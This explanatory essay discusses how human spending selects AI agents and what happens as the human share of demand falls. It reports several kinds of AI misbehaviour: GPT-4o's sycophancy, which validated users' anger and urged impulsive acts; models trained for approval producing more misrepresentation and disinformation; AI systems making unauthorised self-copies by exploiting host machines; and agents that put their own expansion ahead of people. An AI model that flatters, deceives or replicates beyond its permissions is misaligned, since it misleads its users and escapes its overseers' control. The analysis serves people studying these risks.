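# Human demand as a selection force on AI agents, and what happens as the human share of the economy falls

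## What does it mean for human demand to select AI agents?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as writing and testing a program or running an online shop. Developers release many versions of their agents. They run more copies of the versions customers pay for, build the next versions on those, and switch off the ones users abandon. Human demand is the spending, instructions and votes through which people decide which AI systems spread. It therefore shapes AI somewhat as farmers' choices have shaped wheat.

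Today AI agents compete for money that comes almost entirely from people, or from firms and governments that people own and run. That could change if AI systems did most of the work, held property and bought from one another for their own purposes. To work out how much of the pressure toward useful AI would then remain, we need both evolutionary theory, which explains how variants spread, and economics, which explains who pays.

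### Variation, inheritance and copying

Selection is the process by which variants that get more copying or funding become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual test for it: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and different variants multiply at different rates. The test does not require genes, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates this with web browsers. Google's Chrome spread as users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which struggled with modern websites, and Chrome's design spread further when Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology.

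AI systems vary because developers release different models, firms fine-tune them (train them further on their own data), and users give them different prompts. The same model can work as a cautious legal assistant in one office and a pushy sales agent in another. Some variation now comes from AI itself. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system in which agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the changes that worked.

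Inheritance is looser in AI than in biology. A developer can copy a model exactly, continue training it, or distil it, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs. Even a developer who starts from nothing reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that did well before, as Hendrycks notes. Companies also imitate each other. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that so much copying between lineages blurs the lines of descent and makes AI a poor match for textbook Darwinism. That seems right, and it means that what spreads is often a trait, such as a readiness to work for hours without asking permission, rather than any one company's model.

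Looser inheritance also speeds up change. Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of evolution mathematically, starting each from the same population after a change in the environment. If individuals inherit only fixed behaviour, the population adapts as the better-suited ones outgrow the rest, which can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare. If individuals also pass on what they have learned, adaptation doesn't have to wait for the rare ones to multiply. It is faster still if they generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, provided that learning works well enough. AI development has elements of all three, so AI will probably soon show whatever traits the market rewards.

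Human demand acts through the remaining condition, different rates of multiplication. The fitness of a type of AI agent is the rate at which developers and users copy, deploy or fund it relative to its rivals. Lo and Zhao's model measures fitness as the expected logarithm of a lineage's growth factor per generation. They use the logarithm because growth compounds. A population that doubles and then halves returns to its original size, even though its average growth factor is 1.25. High fitness doesn't imply merit, since Hendrycks lists both usefulness and the appearance of usefulness among the traits that help an AI product spread.

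### Selection and design

A developer who trains a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes is designing it, because she picks the trait beforehand. Selection happens afterwards, when buyers compare her model with others and some models gain market share. Design and selection constantly mix, since developers design what they expect to sell, and people disagree about how much the designers' foresight changes the outcome.

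Hendrycks expects competition among companies and militaries to favour agents that deceive, seek power and observe weak moral constraints, because an agent that will break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will. Boudry and Friederich reply that he conflates two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning, captured by Lewontin's test, covers any process with variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, including dog breeding. The narrow meaning is blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces, and this is what produces the selfishness common in wild animals. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. For Boudry and Friederich, domestication depends on who controls reproduction, so AI is still domesticated because people decide which systems to release. They add that domesticated AI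 isn't necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI for lethality.

The biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control copying. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment, where selfish replication reliably produces cheating and parasitism even in very simple systems. Boudry accepts the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry respond that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems by outward behaviour and so have limited means of testing for rare catastrophic failures. The two sides disagree about how close AI is to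 copying itself unsupervised and how reassuring human control is in the meantime, but neither side defends allowing such copying.

In a consumer market, people choose which products to use, but no one person chooses the overall result. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when owners favour certain animals and change the breed without intending to. Similarly, if millions of customers each preferred the assistant that agreed with them, they would together select for flattering AI, though none of them intended to.

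### Customers, principals and voters

People exert this pressure in three roles. As customers, they decide which developers earn revenue. As principals (the people or organisations an agent acts for), they give instructions, grant or refuse access to a bank account, and stop an agent that misbehaves. As voters, they influence what governments ban from sale and what they buy, at least while governments have reason to heed voters. These roles can conflict. Someone may enjoy using a product she would vote to restrict, and a firm may buy an agent for its speed and then forbid it to act without approval.

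In aviation, the roles have reinforced each other. Boudry and Friederich attribute the industry's improving safety to engineering, regulation, and passengers who punish airlines that neglect safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. A plane crash is hard to miss, though, while users may never find out about much of what an AI agent does badly.

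### Why economies have mostly served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that human demand has had so much force until now because economies could not run without people, as workers or as buyers. On this account, markets have no built-in concern for people, and economies have served them tolerably well partly because of this dependence. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the labor share, the fraction of national income that pays for human work, has stayed near 60% for over a century.

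Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly looking after their own interests, keep a long supply chain going. She has the money mainly because somebody pays for her work too. People sometimes steer this system on purpose, through boycotts, strikes, donations or purchases in line with their values, but they steer it far more through ordinary shopping and jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this everyday influence because we have never seen an economy without it.

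AI that can replace people across most cognitive work would remove the dependence on both sides. Firms would adopt it because their rivals had. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while training a human expert takes years, and employers of humans face minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions that have few equivalents for AI. The expectation of automation would discourage people from learning skills, which would make automation more necessary. As wages disappeared, households would lose their purchasing power unless governments redistributed on an unprecedented scale.

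Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions while most economic activity goes into AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities.

This argument conflates a fall in the labor share with a loss of influence for human demand as a whole. Taken alone, a fall in the labor share moves spending from workers to owners, who are also people. It could drastically change *which* people select AI, but people would still be selecting it. Human demand as a whole loses its force only if money goes to ends that no person chose. Kulveit and colleagues also consider this possibility (they mention AI systems that effectively own themselves), but a shrinking wage bill does not establish it. The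 70% figure also doesn't measure how human the economy is now, because the rest of GDP is mostly investment and government purchases, and people decide on those too.

### Derived demand and the human share

Economists call demand for an input "derived demand" when the buyer wants the input only because it helps to supply something else. For example, a bakery buys flour because its customers want bread. Most trade between businesses comes from derived demand, and trade between AI agents can too. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes an "agentic market" in which a consumer states goals and limits, her assistant agent queries and negotiates with the agents of many firms, and humans take part mainly at the beginning and the end.

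Suppose a woman pays an assistant agent $100 to arrange a weekend trip. The assistant pays a booking agent $60, the booking agent pays $30 to an agent that sells price data, and the data agent pays $10 to one that rents out computing power. Three of the four payments, and half of the $200 total, go from one AI to another, but all of them depend on a person wanting a trip. If the trip goes badly, she can drop the assistant, which gives the assistant a reason to drop the booking agent, and so on down the chain, as long as each buyer can work out which supplier was at fault.

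Selection depends on the human share of demand, *q*. Of the spending that AI agents compete for, *q* is the fraction that ultimately serves goals that people chose. In the example, *q* is 1. It would still be 1 if the agents split the job into three thousand tiny purchases, so the number of AI-to-AI transactions does not measure *q*. Estimating *q* would require tracing payments to their final use. Economists do something similar when they use input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to assign a factory's emissions to the consumers of its products.

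The assistant's payment is a proxy purchase, which an agent makes for a principal with the principal's money. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) calls an AI in this position a "proxy consumer". In own-account AI spending, by contrast, an AI system, or an entity run by one, spends on goals that no person set. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes one way this might begin. The human owner of a company run by AI might find it worthwhile to give the AI a "salary" by letting it use some company assets for its own goals.

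Suppose the computing agent in the example kept $2 in this way and later spent it on extra copies of itself that were of no use to anyone. A customer paid the $2 as part of the price of a holiday, but it became own-account spending when the agent spent it. Human wages work the same way, since the barista decides what to buy with the coffee drinker's money. So if AI systems keep part of what people pay them, *q* can fall even while people go on buying exactly what they want.

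It is sometimes unclear whether spending counts as human demand. For example, a firm's shareholders might stop paying attention while its AI manager reinvests every profit in more data centres. Formally, the money serves the shareholders, but it is debatable whether anyone chose the purpose it is spent on.

### A threshold for the human share

How large *q* must be depends on what each kind of money rewards. Another example with invented numbers illustrates this using two types of agent. A human-serving agent uses resources to benefit people even where this slows its own spread. An expansion-oriented agent prioritizes putting resources into more copies, hardware or capital over benefiting people. In this example, earnings of 1 are just enough to keep an agent's existing copies running, and anything above that pays for new copies.

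The human-serving agent earns 1.2 per unit of human spending and 0.95 per unit of other spending. The expansion-oriented agent earns 0.8 and 1.05. With a share *q* of human spending, their average earnings are:

- human-serving: 1.2*q* + 0.95(1 − *q*) = 0.95 + 0.25*q*
- expansion-oriented: 0.8*q* + 1.05(1 − *q*) = 1.05 − 0.25*q*

The two agents earn the same at *q* = 0.2, and the human-serving agent spreads faster than its rival only when *q* is higher. At *q* = 0.5 it earns 1.075 against its rival's 0.925, and the ratio of its numbers to its rival's doubles in under five rounds. At *q* = 0.1 it earns 0.975 against 1.025, and that ratio halves in about fourteen rounds.

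People can therefore be a minority of the market and still decide which type of agent spreads, if their spending strongly favours one type and other spending only slightly favours the other. In this example, human spending favours the human-serving agent by 0.4, while other spending favours its rival by 0.1. The threshold for *q* is the smaller gap divided by the sum of the two, or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The example holds *q* fixed, which is optimistic. If expansion-oriented agents spent their own earnings, *q* would fall as they multiplied, and 0.2 would become a tipping point.

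The pressure weakens when *q* falls, but also when buyers misjudge what serves them. Suppose the expansion-oriented agent fools them more often, so that human spending pays the two types 1.05 and 0.95 instead of 1.2 and 0.8. The threshold then rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although nobody has lost purchasing power. Targeting has worsened, meaning that rewards go less reliably to the AI systems that actually helped people. In Lo and Zhao's model, a population that evaluates its variants against a wrong target keeps improving by its own measure while remaining badly adapted, and testing more variants only brings it to the wrong target sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, but perhaps slowly.

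It might be even harder for human demand to select AI agents when agents make purchases on people's behalf. Hadfield and Koh show that AI buyers' mistakes don't necessarily distort market prices if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. But copies of the same agent working for thousands of customers are likely to make the same mistake, so their errors wouldn't be independent.

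The other way is for agents to stop needing revenue from people, or from anyone. If the expansion-oriented agent has the original earnings plus an extra 0.3 per round from assets it already holds, regardless of what it sells, it loses ground only when *q* is above 0.8. With an extra 0.4 or more, the human-serving agent cannot pull ahead even when every customer is human. Income from capital could have this effect, and so could stolen computing power. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host machines. A copy still needs hardware and electricity, so it depends on customers if it has to earn them, but not if it runs on a hijacked server.

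## What does human demand reward in AI systems today?

The human share of demand, *q*, is still close to 1, so if people's choices reliably produce AI that helps them, we should see it now.

### How people's choices reach the models

People reward AI systems most obviously with money. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026), up from 500 million in spring 2025 (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). More than 100 million of them pay, according to a December brief from the Chinese news site DoNews that cites Bloomberg (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). So only about one user in twelve pays, and subscription revenue mostly reflects what that minority wants.

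Businesses are the other paying customers. About 2.5 million of them use OpenAI's products, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Many connect their own software to the models through an API, and a sudden change can break that software. OpenAI therefore promises at least six months' notice before it retires most generally available models, unless safety or legal problems require it to move faster. Some developers with large enough contracts may also be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

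People who pay nothing still influence models through ratings, which can change how the next version behaves, whereas a purchase only changes how widely a model spreads. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt, one or more reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer can supply one of these signals. Developers also run A/B tests, where they give a small group of users a candidate model and compare that group's ratings and usage with everyone else's.

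Public leaderboards collect a similar kind of judgment. On a typical one, visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the one they think is better, and the votes determine how models rank. Developers advertise high ranks, so the votes can bring in customers who never visited the site. But voters see only the two answers and never find out what happens to people who act on them.

The developer makes the final decision about which models to withdraw. Users can sometimes overturn it, as they did with GPT-4o.

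### The GPT-4o case

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. A week later, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

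User feedback was probably one of several causes of the sycophancy. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

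Users' approval also helped the update get through review. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Within two days of the full rollout, early usage and feedback convinced OpenAI that this was a mistake. It began restoring the previous version on April 28.

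Users' reactions supported the launch and then, within days, helped to reverse it. A plausible explanation is that users don't mind a single flattering answer but notice the pattern over many conversations. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its review process and promising to block launches over behaviour problems even when users' immediate reactions in A/B tests are good.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. In a Reddit question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, many users complained that the new model was dumber and asked for the old one back. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many of the requests came from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for subscribers. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o's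 style, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) calls people-pleasing.

The campaign, which its supporters call Keep4o, had no further success. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 traces the campaign's history in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching emotional or sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, which OpenAI defended as a safety measure. In November, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated users over long conversations. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

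A petition to keep GPT-4o had reached 23,930 signatures by October 2026, and about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices after it removed the model. Campaigners first wanted the model back, then asked OpenAI to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that others could run it, and by July one coalition was asking for at least a promise not to delete them. Some users had already started building imitations, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Business customers kept access for longer, but OpenAI will shut down the remaining GPT-4o text models in its standard API on January 14, 2027.

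The 0.1% figure is a less neutral measure of demand than it looks. One of the petitions noted that ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically, that users had to switch back by hand, and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. OpenAI had set these defaults and then cited the resulting usage as its reason. Still, ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users that February, so 0.1% could have meant several hundred thousand people a day. Even if a group that size is very unhappy, a developer may have too little commercial reason to serve it.

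OpenAI's later models kept some of what those users liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who had wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got more personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This fits the earlier point that selection on AI often spreads a trait rather than any one company's model. A developer can try to keep warmth without sycophancy, but it's unclear how well users can tell the two apart.

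### Training models to win customers, voters and readers

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, but El and Zou (2025) isolated the effect of competing for approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

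For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. "Rejection fine-tuning" taught it to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, and "text feedback" also taught it to predict the audience's comments. They then matched each trained model against its original version on 1,024 new items per market and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content.

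These are the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

| Market | Model | Win rate after training | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
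| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of the six rows, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The individual falsehoods were often small. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

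The paper's abstract makes sales gains and deception look more closely linked than they were. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. Even if each of those pitches won a sale that an honest pitch would have lost, they would explain only about a third of a percentage point of Llama's gain of nearly six. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. The sales experiment therefore suggests more strongly that competition does little to prevent deception than that models win by deceiving. The social media result for Qwen is more worrying, since disinformation nearly tripled.

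The audiences were simulated, which limits what we can conclude. One language model played every customer and voter, and it may prefer writing that resembles its own. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar attributes instead of biographies, the trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly, so those two harms seem to depend heavily on the audience.

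El and Zou also tested one result on people. Participants compared product descriptions from the trained and original Llama models and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly what the simulation predicted, so the gain in persuasiveness held for people too. But nobody in the experiment received a product, returned it or left a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, and the experiment left out most of the ways buyers in a market can do this.

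### Do users prefer flattery?

People say they want the truth from AI, but their ratings in experiments are less consistent with this. In an international survey cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value when describing what they expect from AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), however, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and considered the sycophantic model more capable and more moral.

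A choice between competing assistants is closer to what happens in a market. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

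This doesn't show that the majority chose badly, since someone who wants comfort and gets it has received what she wanted. But Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, in which participants with the sycophantic assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A user who felt a little worse about her friends would have no obvious reason to blame the assistant, and participants rated their conversations with the sycophantic assistant as more helpful.

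Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to act as an objective assistant, a mildly sycophantic one or a strongly sycophantic one, and left a fourth version with its default behaviour. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the default.

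But the sycophantic versions did no better than the default. Users seem to have punished disagreement without rewarding extra flattery, though each study had only about 50 people per version and could have missed a modest difference. If that holds more widely, demand would make models less blunt without making them ever more flattering. Even that outcome is not very reassuring, because the default version already gave up many correct answers under pressure. Participants also had little to lose from an inaccurate assistant when discussing four-day work weeks, and they might have valued accuracy more when filing their taxes.

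### Do buyers reward accuracy or punish harm?

Some users object to flattery, which can make them trust a developer less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) covers discussions among ChatGPT users, some of whom complained that praise had become meaningless because the model would validate anything. Such a loss of trust appeared in about 1.3% of the discussions, though the study doesn't show how many of these users stopped using ChatGPT. Others welcomed the validation, and some treated ChatGPT as an accessible substitute for therapy.

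The evidence that businesses reward reliability is mostly indirect. OpenAI advises them to run typical requests through both the old and the new model and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. A firm that does this can catch errors that a chat user would miss, and has reason to, because its own customers will complain. The long notice periods suggest that businesses care enough about predictable behaviour for OpenAI to accommodate them. Neither fact shows how much extra a business will pay for a more accurate model.

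The April 2025 reversal is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing something because it was bad for users. The lawsuits over GPT-4o also put pressure on OpenAI, but the company said it retired the model because of low usage.

### Counterfeit utility

Checking AI output takes time and skill, so buyers may rationally decide not to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this problem. The paper uses the term "counterfeit utility" for output that passes the available tests and looks valuable but fails to do what people wanted. The AI system need not intend to deceive anyone. The paper's examples include an educational AI that raises students' satisfaction scores by quietly giving them the answers, and a program that passes all its tests but contains a serious security flaw.

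The argument rests on two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of human verification depends on the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the result to become clear, divided by the checker's relevant experience. Cheaper computing does little to reduce the second cost. A firm will use AI without checking it when the AI is cheaper than a worker and verification would cost more than it is worth to the firm. If other people bear part of the damage from failures, the firm will skip checks that would be worthwhile for society.

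Catalini and colleagues write the total amount of counterfeit output as

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*

where *L* is the amount of work AI agents do, *s* is the share of it that people can afford to verify, and *τ* measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. Suppose that agents do 100 units of work, people can verify 60% of it, and *τ* is 0.9. Then *X* is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100, or 4 units. If agents later do 1,000 units and people can verify only 30%, *X* rises to 70. The work has grown tenfold and the counterfeit part more than seventeenfold, although the agents are exactly as well aligned as before.

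Catalini and colleagues warn that a second AI used to check the first may miss the same errors, particularly if the two learned from similar data. Its approval would then make buyers more confident in the first one's mistakes.

The formula defines a quantity that the paper doesn't measure. The formula also makes the buyer's position look somewhat worse than it has to be, because a firm can discipline a supplier without verifying every output. It can inspect one job in fifty and cancel the contract if it finds cheating, which may be enough when an expert can recognise the fault on inspection. Spot checks work much less well when the fault takes years to appear, as with a student who never learned to solve problems alone.

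Catalini and colleagues also observe that the first widely adopted AI products produced output that people can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. This seems right for images and roughly right for code. For chat, the sycophancy experiments suggest that people can quickly check whether an answer is pleasant and fluent but often can't tell whether it is true.

### What strong demand selects for

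Strong human demand seems to select for whatever buyers notice before deciding whether to come back, which includes a lot of real value. Buyers notice whether an assistant is fast, whether they can afford it and whether its code runs, and developers who neglect these things lose customers. Demand also selects for accuracy when mistakes surface quickly and hurt the buyer. A developer selling a coding agent is therefore under more pressure to make it accurate than one selling an assistant that gives marriage advice.

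Demand selects much more weakly against harm that arrives late or that the user can't trace to the AI. It may not select at all against harm to people who aren't customers. In El and Zou's markets, the people who would pay for the AI are the seller, the candidate and the influencer. An influencer whose posts spread further because they exaggerate a death toll has reason to keep paying, and the misinformed readers can't withdraw their business because they aren't customers. If shoppers delegate their purchases to AI agents, sellers will have reason to train their models to persuade those agents instead.

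People or their firms were the customers in every case here, but the models still learned to flatter and sometimes mislead them. Demand rewarded the wrong behavior, so giving people more money to spend on AI wouldn't fix the problem unless they also got better at telling which systems had helped.

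## How much do AI agents already buy, and whose preferences do they follow?

In the cases so far, people judged an AI system's output themselves, if sometimes badly. When someone tells an agent to find and buy a product, the agent judges the product and may also hold the money. We can see how often this happens most easily in a payment system for software where payments are publicly recorded.

### How software pays for a web request

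Every reply from a website carries a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. Code 402, "Payment Required", lay dormant until May 2025, when the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that uses the code to charge for web requests. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, explains the process for TRM Labs, a firm that analyses blockchains (public ledgers of digital payments):

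1. An agent requests something that costs money, such as a database lookup.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The agent repeats the request and attaches a digitally signed authorisation to pay.
4. Another company, the facilitator, checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the ledger's transaction fee.

Nearly all the money moves as USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. The agent doesn't need a credit card or an account with the seller, and no person approves the payment. Sellers can charge a tenth of a cent, which is less than the processing fee on a card payment.

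The protocol doesn't require an agent, though. Anyone can write a simple script that follows the same four steps and leaves the same record.

### Many payments, little money

Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics firm, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), which reported these figures in Fortune, gives no dollar total, but more than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

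Hodge found that x402 had processed 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025. They totaled about $52.7 million, an average of 26 cents each. US consumers spend that total in under two minutes.

Much of this money still wasn't commerce. Hodge removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This cut the total by about half, to $25.62 million. Hodge then used two tests to estimate how much of the rest came from agents. The permissive test counted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required the payer to do this for months, and either to have paid more than one seller or to appear in a public registry of agents. Agents apparently accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.62 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in sixteen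 months.

These tests could miss real agents. They classify a payer that always pays the same price as a script, but many agents may have one job and buy the same service every time. The screen for thin traffic would also remove an honest new seller with nine customers. But a script that calls several services at different prices would pass the permissive test.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, asked instead whether each payment reached anyone other than the payer. The usual signs of fake trading are automation, regular timing and identical tiny amounts, and a genuine agent shows all of them. So they traced where each wallet's money came from and where the recipient sent it next, and they grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds. They covered 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million:

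- 21.2% of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop.
- 63.8% stayed inside a group of linked wallets.
- 15.0% reached someone outside any group that the study could identify.

Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then all stopped within the same two seconds. In another case, a funder put $10,000 into 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one hub. The hub returned more than 98% of the money it received to the funder.

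Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent payers to sellers in x402's main catalogue. Their upper limit for genuine commerce is $20.3 million, which is everything they couldn't prove fictitious. The gap is wide partly because some linked wallets may belong to a platform that holds money for real customers. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base direct payments to only 811 recipients, and only 249 of those have ever earned at least $10.

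The number of payments is easy to inflate because facilitators cover the fees. All 136.7 million payments cost them about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. Some of Chainalysis's evidence of growth has the same weakness. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within a month. Chainalysis takes this to mean that developers are funding ongoing work. But someone running many scripted wallets would also fund them and start using them immediately. In one large group that Ling and colleagues examined, 70% of the paying wallets made their first payment on the same day.

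A cumulative count also hides any decline, because it can't fall. In *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, Adams (2026) reported in September that x402 volume had dropped 93% during 2026. Hodge found that the number of active agents peaked mid-year and that they moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

Published dollar totals vary widely with the definition used. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks exactly like any other authorised USDC transfer on a blockchain. The data company Bitquery used a broad filter and found $2.59 billion in August, but most of that amount went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Ling and colleagues found that counting every authorised transfer on Base, instead of only those from known facilitators, would have raised the number of payments by less than 3% but their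 total value from $44 million to $772 million.

### Purchases the ledger misses

The x402 data leave out most of the ways an agent could spend large sums. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* separates consumer-sized purchases by agents, which mostly use cards, from the tiny payments that x402 handles. Visa makes money from cards, but the distinction makes sense because an agent buying a $300 flight can use its owner's card and gets little benefit from a system for sub-cent payments.

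Consumers have been slow to delegate such purchases. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* reports that US adoption stayed low until OpenAI discontinued the feature, and describes consumers' interest in purchasing agents as lukewarm but growing.

Purchases that agents make for companies are harder to see. If a firm's coding agent rents extra servers, the cost normally appears on the firm's monthly cloud bill, which lists the supplier and the amount but not whether an engineer or an agent decided to rent them. Agents could therefore already direct far more business spending than passes through x402, without any public record of it.

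An agent can also determine a purchase without making the payment. Someone who asks a chatbot which dishwasher to buy, then orders the one it recommends, makes an ordinary card payment. This matters as much for selection as a purchase by the agent, because the maker of the recommended dishwasher gets the sale either way.

### Spending someone else's money

Almost everything described so far is a proxy purchase, made with the principal's money. According to Grigera Naón, a developer typically gives an agent an allowance by loading a wallet with USDC, which the agent spends on live data, code tools or help from a more capable model as it works. This is derived demand, like the payments between agents in the earlier weekend trip example.

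On a blockchain, payments an AI agent makes for itself would look the same as payments it makes for a person. The ledger shows which wallet signed a payment but not who chose its purpose, and few people register themselves as an agent's owner. But even if AI systems had made all $25.62 million of Hodge's screened payments for themselves, the human share of demand, *q*, would still round to 1.

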